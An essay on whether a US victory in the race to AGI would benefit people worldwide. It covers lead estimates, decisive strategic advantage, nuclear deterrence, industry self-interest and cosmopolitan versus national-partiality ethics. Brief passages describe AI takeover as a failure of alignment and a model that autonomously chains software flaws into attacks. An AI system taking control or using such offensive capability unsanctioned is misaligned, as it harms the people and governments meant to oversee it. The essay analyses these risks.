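# Would It Be Good for the United States to Win the Race to AGI? National Victory and Cosmopolitan Ethics

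## The claim that America must win, and who makes it

Several AI companies say their goal is to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and a common view in American politics is that the United States must build it before China does. Supporters of this view think that very capable AI is coming, that the country that builds it first will gain great power over the others, and that the world will be safer or freer if that country is America. Officials of both parties, company heads and many AI safety researchers accept some version of this view.

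The view combines an outcome, winning, with a policy, racing. Winning means that American developers or the American government get AGI first and keep a lead that matters, while racing means making decisions about AI mainly to be first, even when that makes AI less safe. A person can welcome the outcome and still oppose the policy.

### The terms of the debate

AGI is AI that matches the most competent humans across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or organisation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect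 AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. AI systems already do much of the engineering that goes into new AI systems, and better systems would do it faster, producing still better ones. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion. It is the main reason people think a lead of a few months could matter, because whoever enters the loop first might pull away from everyone else.

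The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the rest of the world. An AI that could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, for instance, might neutralize that rival's nuclear deterrent. But Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence, and that other analysts expect spies to erase any lead.

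Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend. Present methods are imperfect, and the failure people fear most is an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than any human group end up in control. This matters to the claim that America must win, because a country would not win by building a superintelligence it could not control.

The United States tries to stay ahead mainly through export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad or require a licence for the sale. American and allied firms make the best AI chips and the machines that produce them, so Washington has a large say in who can buy them. The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on sales to China in October 2022.

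### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

The American worry goes back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts what followed. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared and urged a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, key Biden officials grew concerned about AGI itself, and the belief spread in policy circles that whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance.

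Two documents from 2024 make the claim most strongly. In June, *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the secret wartime project that built the atomic bomb.

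The Trump administration made winning the AI race official policy on 23 July 2025, when it released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan. The plan's first line declares a race for "global dominance" in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a September 2026 statement by Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made a more careful statement on 14 May 2026. Its *2028* (2026) describes one future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and another in which the two countries are about level. The company wants the American lead because it thinks the political system in which the best AI is developed will shape the rules for everyone. It also dislikes the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line, while the company sees an unending contest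 for advantage.

OpenAI and Meta have made similar arguments. In its advice to the government on the 2025 plan, OpenAI presented a choice between democratic and autocratic AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors move ahead, and in August 2026 he was still stressing the need to slow geopolitical rivals. Specialists on China dispute whether its government is racing for AGI.

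### What the claimants stand to gain

Most of these people would profit if Washington believed them. Shortly after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, the things he had urged the country to build. According to Transformer, the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. OpenAI's advice on the 2025 plan mentions China more than 30 times, and the company used the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Meta funds a group whose advertisements and public statements cite the race with China as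 a reason to oppose state AI laws.

Anthropic has a stake too. It asks for tighter chip controls, measures against Chinese firms that copy American models, and federal help in selling American AI abroad. Each would hold back its competitors or widen its own market.

Each firm's idea of victory closely fits its business. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls the export controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants the controls tightened. An interested party can still be right, and some of these people held their views before there was money in them, but such endorsements are weak evidence either way. The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for two of the research groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

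### Where the contest stands in December 2026

American developers are ahead of Chinese ones by roughly half a year. In the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, with data to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 is American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. An American model still held the record in November 2026, when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174.

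Newer estimates of the gap are close to that average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from early December 2026, puts China six to seven months behind on public releases. The author would add about two months to estimate the true lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

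Some measures show China gaining during 2026. In August NDTV reported a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures from a test called LiveBench, on which the best Chinese model scored 81.1 in September against 83.4 for Anthropic's best. That gap of 3% was down from about 9% in May. A few points on a single test are hard to convert into months, though, and only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese.

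The American lead in computing power is much larger. The explorer in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, launched in October 2026, shows that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The gap is even wider among the top developers. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose figures ChinaTalk uses, the American ones have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. China's own chips will not soon close the gap, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

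Chinese developers have so little computing power that they ought to be further behind than they are. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) erases about half of that lead. Foreign chips also narrow the gap. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, published on 2 December, cites the same institute's estimate that remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's computing supply and smuggled chips for another fifth.

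New American controls may widen the gap. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has said that its model training will slow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could be nine months. That would still be less than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

Nobody seems to know what lead would be enough. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", a remark quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead the country would need before it could slow down. None of them had a clear answer, and the policies she saw implied that a bigger lead is always better.

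### The question from outside

Almost everyone discussed so far speaks for an American government, company or research group. In 2025, someone who was a citizen of neither the US nor China posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, a forum with long-running discussions of AI risk. The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, which controls China's government, and USG stands for the US government. The writer granted, for the sake of argument, that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it, but asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each. The writer did not find it obvious that an outsider should support either.

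Some respondents cited America's courts, free press and elections, and its larger community of safety researchers, as reasons to favor America. One thought the Chinese government would be more likely to share the wealth. Another was doubtful because Americans tend to assume they know what is good for other people.

The most useful reply was that the choice is usually between America reaching AGI six to 12 months before China and reaching it three to six months before, and rarely between AGI in America and AGI in China. That is about right on the figures for late 2026. The alternatives to an American victory also include a shared project and no AGI for now, and a person in Nairobi or São Paulo might prefer either. Scott points out that governments there have their own priorities: Kenya has passed laws to keep data under local control, and Brazil has built its AI strategy around needs such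 as farming and health care.

For such a person to have reason to hope that America wins, four things must be true:

1. There is something to win. Getting AGI first brings a lead that lasts long enough, and counts for enough, to shape what comes after.
2. The winner's identity matters. The world goes differently depending on which country holds the lead.
3. America is the better winner, judged against the outcomes that might really happen instead.
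4. An American victory is better for everyone, including people who live in neither country.

People disagree with the argument at different points. Scott doubts that there is anything to win, because AI development is continuous and has no natural end. Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line but thinks a durable lead is well worth having. Anyone who expects alignment to fail has little reason to care about the winner's nationality, since an AI takeover would leave neither government in charge. Those who say America must win also disagree about who should benefit. The first line of the Trump administration's plan sets the goal of "global dominance", which serves Americans. A Kenyan could accept the whole case for that goal without finding a reason to want it. Anthropic presents its case as one about risks to humanity, so it should give the Kenyan a reason to want an American lead.

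## What "winning" could mean

The Trump administration, Anthropic and Aschenbrenner all want America to win, but they mean different things by winning. It could mean that an American company builds AGI before any Chinese company does, or that the United States stays ahead for months or years. It could mean that the country gains a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate everyone else. Or it could mean that American companies and officials set the rules and make the products that other countries use. These outcomes bring very different amounts of power, and a country that gets AGI first may not achieve any of the others.

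### Building AGI first

Being first achieves little unless the winner uses its head start. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern imagines that America gets AGI a year or two before China. Other countries now know that AGI is possible and have some idea how to build it, so the Chinese government declares a national emergency and sets out to build its own within a year. America has millions of AI workers and could use them to hack Chinese AI projects. It could also bomb those projects, sell China a licence, or just enjoy faster growth until China has AGI too. Gwern challenges supporters of racing to say which of these they would choose, and does not accept asking the AI for a plan as an answer.

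The atomic bomb shows that a head start can be temporary. The United States had the only bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could catch up. An attack might have preserved the monopoly, but as Gwern says, it was never going to happen.

People might not notice who got AGI first. If it is already here, as a few experts think, then American companies almost certainly built it first, Chinese companies followed within months, and neither country gained power over the other.

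### Holding a lead

The value of a lead depends on what the leader can do before others catch up. Anthropic gives the example of its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This kind of advantage is real but short-lived, because it shrinks as defenders fix the flaws and rivals build similar models.

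The value of a lead also depends on how fast the technology is moving. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

Better models do not help much if nobody uses them. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander divides the contest into computing power, models and applications. He estimates that ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years in models. He describes China's plan as accepting that lag for about ten years while it learns to make better chips and gets ahead in applications. If America's AI mostly answers questions from a data centre while China's weaker AI runs factories, drones and missile targeting, China may have the advantage.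 Alexander adds that this plan makes sense only if superintelligence is not coming soon, because a head start in drones would matter little against a superintelligence.

America might stay ahead of China into the late 2030s without ever leading by as much as a year. In *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November 2026), Dan Wang expects China's chips to take at least another decade to come close to competing with America's. But China could make up for some of its shortage by concentrating its chips in one national project, while America's are split among many companies. For this reason, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China only three to six months behind even if America has five times the computing power.

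### The dispute over decisive advantage

Scott Alexander argues in an earlier essay, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, that nobody won a race for electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power. Edison, Ford and Gates got rich, but every developed country now has these technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not. More often, technologies are like stealth bombers, where a country without the best ones still has planes that are only slightly worse. Alexander expects AI to resemble the bombers unless a system improves itself so quickly that it makes thousands of years of progress in a few years.

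Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a state in which somebody has won, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. They think only a decisive strategic advantage would qualify. Its holder could forbid everyone else to build a rival AI, so the advantage might last indefinitely.

People who expect such an advantage usually think the intelligence explosion would produce it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI far above that level, and that the resulting military advantage would overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Anthropic describes a slower version, in which a company with more chips can run more experiments and so gradually gains an advantage in algorithms too. *The three main doctrines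 on the future of AI* (2025) identifies a further assumption, that beyond some point the leader can keep or widen its lead forever.

A country might also come to dominate without fighting, by outgrowing everyone else. At present, if two countries grow at the same exponential rate, one with twice the output of the other stays twice as large. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how AGI could change this. A country could turn its output into more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation, bigger economies grow at a faster rate, so a country that starts out twice as large as its rival will be 11 times as large by the time its own output has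 grown tenfold.

Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. Even if it does, trade weakens the argument that America could outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. America produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could outgrow it. Forethought thinks America might produce more than half, because a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would take its share to about 70%. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

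Copying is a bigger problem. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside America, and competing American companies would want to sell their AI to, say, German manufacturers, so the new robots would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

James Fearon makes the most detailed case that AGI would not bring a military advantage, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by the research organisation RAND. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To change this, AGI would have to allow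 either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, nobody could test the whole plan beforehand, and the defender could add decoys. A missile shield would have to stop missiles that change course at random. Even if the shield worked, the enemy could smuggle small bombs into the country or send them into its ports on undersea drones. Cyberattacks on command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, and countries could isolate those systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. Some limits apply to any AI, however intelligent. For example, if a general chooses where to attack by tossing a coin in private,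 no AI can know the target before the order goes out.

A richer and better-armed country would therefore have limited power over a nuclear rival. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker. He also expects delays between a brilliant design and a working weapon, because people must build factories, settle disputes and train soldiers. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. That is plausible for software that finds security flaws or directs existing drones, but much less plausible for a new missile shield.

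Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he regards mass mind control as fanciful. He also doubts that trying to define superintelligence is useful, since nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair reason to doubt any confident prediction, including Aschenbrenner's.

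Nuclear deterrence also protects only the countries that have it. Fearon accepts that AGI could make armies better at taking territory from countries without nuclear weapons. Brazil and Kenya have none, so the United States might be able to dominate them even if it could not dominate China.

Rivals could act before the leader got far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate, and that each step gives the others something to copy. They cite a scale of five security levels, where a company at the highest level can keep out the best-resourced state spies. AI companies are generally at level two or three. If China could not steal the leading model, it could sabotage or even bomb the data centres that ran it.

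A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks that spying would become much harder once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and there would be nobody to bribe or recruit. The commenter concludes that a head start of years would definitely be enough to outgrow the world if nobody attacked the leader or cut off its trade, and that a head start of months might be enough.

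A lead of about six months probably would not give America a decisive advantage over China. For that to happen, the intelligence explosion would have to be very fast, China would have to fail to copy or disrupt it, and America would have to turn its new designs into working weapons before China caught up. Any one of these could happen, but all three together seem unlikely. A decisive advantage would be more plausible with a two-year lead during an intelligence explosion.

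### Setting the rules and making the products

The Trump administration's plan also has a more commercial goal. The plan, as quoted in the legal publication Lawfare, predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. That country could decide what the most widely used AI systems refuse to do, collect most of the revenue, and cut off customers it disliked. The United States already has some of this power over chips.

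Anthropic, which rejects the idea of a finish line, sees competition on four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** who builds the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** who makes the best use of AI in business and government.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips, models and services the world economy runs on.
- **Resilience:** who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy.

Anthropic thinks intelligence matters most but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

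Some China specialists think this is what is happening. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*, says that China could gain "enormous economic and geopolitical leverage" from cheap, open AI even if America keeps the best models. China also wants to shape the rules for AI. According to Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony*, Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and China has led the creation of a new body for governing AI.

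Influence of this kind can last for decades, but rivals can weaken it. Detroit still makes a lot of cars, for example, but it now shares the market with Toyota. Open models also give their makers less control than paid services do, since a Kenyan company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides.

Both countries could succeed at once, with America selling the most capable systems and China supplying the most widely used ones. Dan Wang, who doubts that anyone will get a decisive strategic advantage, prefers to talk about winning "the AI future". In a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he says America should build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI.

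### What the victory is compared with

Whether an American victory would be good depends partly on what would happen otherwise. China might win, or the two countries might build AGI at almost the same time. Several countries might build it together, or governments might agree not to build it for now. Any attempt to build AGI, by one country or by many, could also end in an AI takeover.

Consider someone who distrusts both governments, but the Chinese one more, and who thinks that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. That person might compare the outcomes like this:

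| Alternative outcome | An American victory looks | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese victory | Better | Voters, courts and the press may restrain an American government |
| A near tie | Better or worse | A clear leader could afford to be careful, but a tie would stop either country from dominating |
| A shared project | Worse | More countries would have a say, with less pressure to hurry |
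| No AGI for now | Worse | Researchers would have more time to work on alignment |

Someone with an illness that AGI might cure could reverse the last row, and someone who thought a shared project would be slow, prone to leaks or easy for a dictator to capture could reverse the row above it. The table also treats America as a single winner, although much depends on which Americans would control the AI.

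People who say that America must win usually have only a Chinese victory in mind as the alternative. They can reply that other outcomes are not available. This is partly right, because if America stopped alone, China might get AGI first a little later. But most people who discuss a pause want both countries to stop. The campaign group Pause AI, which Alexander quotes in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, asks for an international treaty that China would also sign. Such a treaty may be unlikely, but its chances depend partly on what America does.

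As the reply in the LessWrong discussion pointed out, decisions about AI usually just make an American lead longer or shorter. Most will not settle which of these outcomes happens. Tighter chip controls may add a few months to the lead, and a slower release may take some away. A few extra months could decide who dominates the world if Aschenbrenner is right. If Fearon is right, they would bring America some sales, some influence over standards and more time to fix its software before China had a comparable model.

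## Good for whom: cosmopolitan concern and loyalty to one's own country

An American victory could be good for Americans and bad for most other people. Whether it would then be good overall depends on how much the other people count. Moral cosmopolitans think that every person counts equally, whatever their nationality. Defenders of national partiality think that a government may, or must, give extra weight to its own citizens.

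### Citizens of the world

When people asked Diogenes, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, where he came from, he answered that he was a citizen of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), he seems to have meant mainly that he owed no special service to Sinope, his home city. The Stoics, a later school, thought that a good person should help human beings as such, that nobody can help everyone equally well, and that the best way to help is sometimes to move abroad and advise a foreign government. An American AI researcher who followed them would at least ask whether she could do more good in London or Beijing than at home.

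In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant argued that all rational beings belong to one moral community, whose laws come from reason. Jeremy Bentham reached a similar view from the idea that everyone's happiness counts the same.

The usual modern definition of cosmopolitanism comes from Thomas Pogge's *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (1992). Kjartan Koch Mikalsen (2019) summarises its three elements as individualism, universality and generality. Individualism means people are what ultimately matters, so a gain for "America" counts only as a gain for particular people. Universality means every living human being counts equally. Generality means each person counts for everyone, so a Kenyan's interests should matter to an American official as well as to other Kenyans.

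Cosmopolitans have drawn different conclusions from this. In 1972, while refugees from Bengal were dying of hunger, Peter Singer argued that it makes no moral difference whether the person he helps is a neighbour's child or a Bengali ten thousand miles away. Singer's *Outsiders* (2004) defends much the same view against later critics. Charles Beitz's *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) applies to the whole world a theory of justice that John Rawls had designed for a single country. Rawls had asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor. He thought they would allow inequality only where it helped the worst-off. Beitz argued that they should not know their nationality either, so the rule should cover the poorest people in the world.

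Martha Nussbaum's essay *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism* (1994) proposes that American schools teach children to see themselves first as citizens of the world. She accepts that parents should give their own children special care, because children would do badly if every adult tried to look after all of them. Kwame Anthony Appiah's *Cosmopolitanism* (2006) adds that people should value the differences between ways of life. Appiah might therefore object to an AI that made the whole world richer but also more American.

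Strict cosmopolitans, such as Singer, deny that people have any extra basic duty to help their compatriots. They can still approve of helping compatriots when that is the best way to help people in general. Moderate cosmopolitans think that people have duties to everyone and further duties to their compatriots. Pogge (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism*, concedes that the strongest versions of cosmopolitanism leave too little room for duties that come with personal ties, and that the weakest are not distinctive. He defends positions between the two.

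All of these are moral views. Political cosmopolitanism is the further view that some political authority should lie above the nation state. A few of its supporters want a world government, but others want only international bodies with narrow jobs, such as trying war criminals. Pogge would spread authority over units of many sizes so that none dominated. Mikalsen thinks moral cosmopolitanism can be compatible with a world of sovereign states.

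A moral cosmopolitan could therefore want America to win, if this would be best for people everywhere. But Americans have reason to be careful with this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many Romans found cosmopolitanism easy to accept because they identified Rome with the world, so they could serve both at once. The people Rome conquered may not have seen the two as the same. Some early modern writers likewise used the idea of a common human bond to justify wars against peoples they called barbaric.

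### The case for putting Americans first

Suppose an American company builds an AI that can design medicines and run most of a business. An official in Washington must decide whether to ban its sale abroad for two years. The ban would give American firms a head start and make Americans richer. Kenyan patients would wait two more years for some medicines, and Kenyan firms would lose customers to American ones.

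A strict cosmopolitan who cared about total welfare would add up the gains and losses. There are about 340 million Americans and 7.9 billion other people, or about 23 foreigners for every American. The ban would therefore do more harm than good if the average foreigner lost more than a twenty-third of what the average American gained. Even counting each American as ten foreigners would not justify the ban if the average foreigner lost half as much as the average American gained. To defend the ban, the official would need to show that foreigners would lose very little, or that their losses should hardly count.

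David Miller, a leading defender of national loyalty, compares nationality to relationships such as friendship. People who treat their friends exactly like strangers do not really have friends, because friendship partly consists of special obligations. If nationality is like this, the official owes Americans something that she does not owe Kenyans. The obvious objection is that most Americans will never meet each other. Singer adds that many people once felt just as strongly that they owed more to members of their own race, so the feeling alone does not show that the obligation is real.

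Singer accepts partiality within families. Some Israeli kibbutzim tried to raise their children communally, but mothers crept into the nurseries at night to hold their own children. Singer concludes that parental love is very hard to suppress and good for children, so everyone has a reason to allow it. He doubts that loyalty to compatriots is as deep or as useful, since rich people often show little natural affection for poor people in their own country.

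Miller, in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, replies that critics who call nationality morally arbitrary assume what they need to prove. This seems right but incomplete. Nobody chooses their parents or their nationality, but few people think that this lack of choice cancels their duties to their parents. Miller still has to show that nationality resembles family more than it resembles race.

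He also imagines a vitamin that lengthens life and is unequally distributed around the world, and argues that discovering it would change our understanding of the problem. AGI might have a similar effect. If it could cure most diseases, people might come to see those cures as something everyone needs for a decent life, and even Miller thinks that countries have some duty to protect foreigners' basic rights. An official who agreed with him could give American firms a head start in business software but might have to let the medicines go abroad.

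Samuel Scheffler thinks that special responsibilities come from relationships that people have good reason to value. These responsibilities can conflict with equal concern. *Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* illustrates this with a case in which two people need the same scarce resource, and one has a special relationship with the person giving it out while the other needs it more. If an American official has a single dose of medicine, equal concern favors giving it to a very sick Kenyan, and special responsibility favors giving it to a slightly sick American. Moderate cosmopolitans give weight to both but disagree about how to balance them. Scheffler also sees a problem when people who are already well off owe each other extra help, because everyone else falls further behind. An AGI whose benefits went first to Americans would be an extreme example.

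Another argument for favoring Americans appeals to reciprocity. Americans pay taxes and obey laws that benefit other Americans, so they deserve something back. Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, points out that reciprocity would require countries to give foreign workers full benefits and would let them abandon citizens too disabled to contribute. Reciprocity would also entitle many foreigners to a share of AI's benefits, because American models run on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines and learned from text that people wrote all over the world.

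Rawls himself did not think his theory of justice should cover the whole world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he proposed separate rules for relations between peoples. Under these rules, rich countries must help poor ones develop decent institutions and respect human rights, but after that, how much richer they are does not matter. So once Kenya had decent institutions, the official could ban foreign sales even if Americans ended up a hundred times richer than Kenyans.

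Rawls supports this with an example of two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises while the other prefers a slower, more pastoral life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. He thinks it would be unacceptable to tax the first country to help the second. Singer replies that the same objection could be made to taxing a hard-working person to help a relaxed one, yet Rawls supports redistribution within countries. The example is also a poor match for AGI, since Kenya, for instance, never had enough computing power to choose between building AI and a quieter life.

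Goodin defends loyalty to compatriots in a way that a strict cosmopolitan could accept. Hospitals assign each patient to a particular doctor because patients get better care that way than if every doctor spent a little time on each of them. Goodin thinks national borders serve the same purpose. Everyone has duties to everyone else, and dividing the world into countries makes each government responsible for some of the people. An American official can concentrate on Americans because Kenya has its own officials.

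This division of responsibility works only if the other officials can do their jobs. If a hospital forgets to assign a patient to a doctor, all of its doctors become responsible for that patient. Goodin argues that all states are likewise responsible for refugees and for people whose governments have too few resources to look after them. He thinks there are so many such people that favoring compatriots is often wrong in the world as it is. Singer agrees, noting that $1,000 is three times the average annual income in some countries but would barely support an American family for a month.

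AGI could weaken Goodin's defence further. Kenya's government can build hospitals and negotiate trade deals, but it may be able to do little for its citizens if foreign AI systems do most of the world's work. The US government would then have less excuse for looking after only Americans, and far more to share.

### When extra care becomes harm

Most defenders of national partiality think governments may give their own citizens extra help, but few think governments may seriously harm other people to do it. Goodin shows that governments sometimes owe foreigners more restraint than they owe their own citizens. Under international law as he describes it, a government may dam a river within its borders even if some of its citizens downstream suffer, but it may not do the same to a river that flows into another country. It may also draft its own citizens into the army, but not foreigners.

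Citizens bear such burdens partly because they belong to a state that helps them in other ways. Foreigners do not get that help, so they should not have to bear them. Goodin gives the example of an American law that limited the liability of nuclear power companies to $560 million per accident. If a reactor in Detroit had melted down and polluted Canada, international law would not have recognised that limit for Canadian victims. Congress might similarly limit what Americans could claim after an AI accident, but Canadians would not have to accept the limit.

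Governments do not always take this much care. Singer mentions NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, which NATO limited to air strikes. None of its own forces died in combat, but the bombing killed about 500 Kosovar, Serb and Chinese civilians.

Pogge's later chapter *Cosmopolitanism* gives a reason to doubt that the two-year ban on foreign sales is only a failure to help. It may seem so because Kenyans would not lose any medicine they already had, and firms lose customers to better-equipped rivals all the time. But rich countries have used the World Trade Organization to make patents on medicines enforceable almost everywhere. The patents stop other companies from making cheap copies, so some poor patients go without drugs that would save their lives. Pogge argues that rich countries are doing more than failing to help these patients, because they designed and enforce the rules that keep the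 drugs away from them. The same argument would apply if an American AI invented a cure and Washington stopped Kenyans from copying it.

For this reason, Pogge allows loyalty in some parts of life but not in others. A mother may put her children first when she decides where to live, but she should not do so when she serves on a jury. An official may favor Americans when she plans American schools. But Pogge thinks she should give everyone's interests equal weight when she helps write rules for the whole world.

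Now suppose that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to stop every other country from ever building advanced AI. The usual defences of partiality would not support this:

- **Goodin's argument** assumes that other people have governments that can protect them. No government could protect its citizens from the United States. Goodin considers whether his view would let a poor country become a colony of a rich one. He replies that it would do so only if the people had no strong interest in running their own affairs and the rulers really looked after them.
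- **Miller's argument** applies to every nation. If belonging to a self-governing nation matters to Americans, it matters to Kenyans too, and permanent American control would take it away from them.
- **Rawls's rules** treat peoples as free and independent, and allow them to fight only in self-defence or against grave abuses of human rights.

Oddly, a strict cosmopolitan might find permanent dominance easier to accept. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go could support it if the Americans in charge governed well enough. Pogge, who cares about people's freedom as well as their welfare, would worry about despotism. So would anyone who doubted that the rulers would stay kind for centuries if nobody could remove them.

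A supporter of American dominance could reply that the alternatives are worse. If either America or China were certain to dominate the world, America might wrong people less than China would. If rival AI projects were likely to kill everyone, a monopoly could save the people it controlled. These arguments might succeed, but they depend on what would happen to everyone. The benefit to Americans adds little to them, because loyalty to Americans can justify giving them extra help but not ruling over other people. People also disagree about whether American power would wrong foreigners even if America never used it.

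A temporary lead is much easier to justify than a permanent one. If America gets AGI six months before China, and other countries can catch up, those countries' governments can still protect their own citizens. Americans may enjoy some of the benefits first, as they often have with new medicines.

### Judging as a citizen of neither country

In the LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. asked how an outsider like him would fare under each government's AGI. Americans and Chinese people can use his question to test their own impartiality by judging each country's victory as if they were citizens of neither.

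The test helps separate reasons that matter to outsiders from those that matter only at home. For example, American voters can remove a bad president but Brazilians cannot, so American elections help Brazilians only if American voters care about Brazil, or if elections make the government less dangerous to people in general. The respondent who expected China to share the wealth from AGI more equally seems to have been thinking mainly of Chinese people, and a government can be generous to its own citizens while giving nothing to anyone else.

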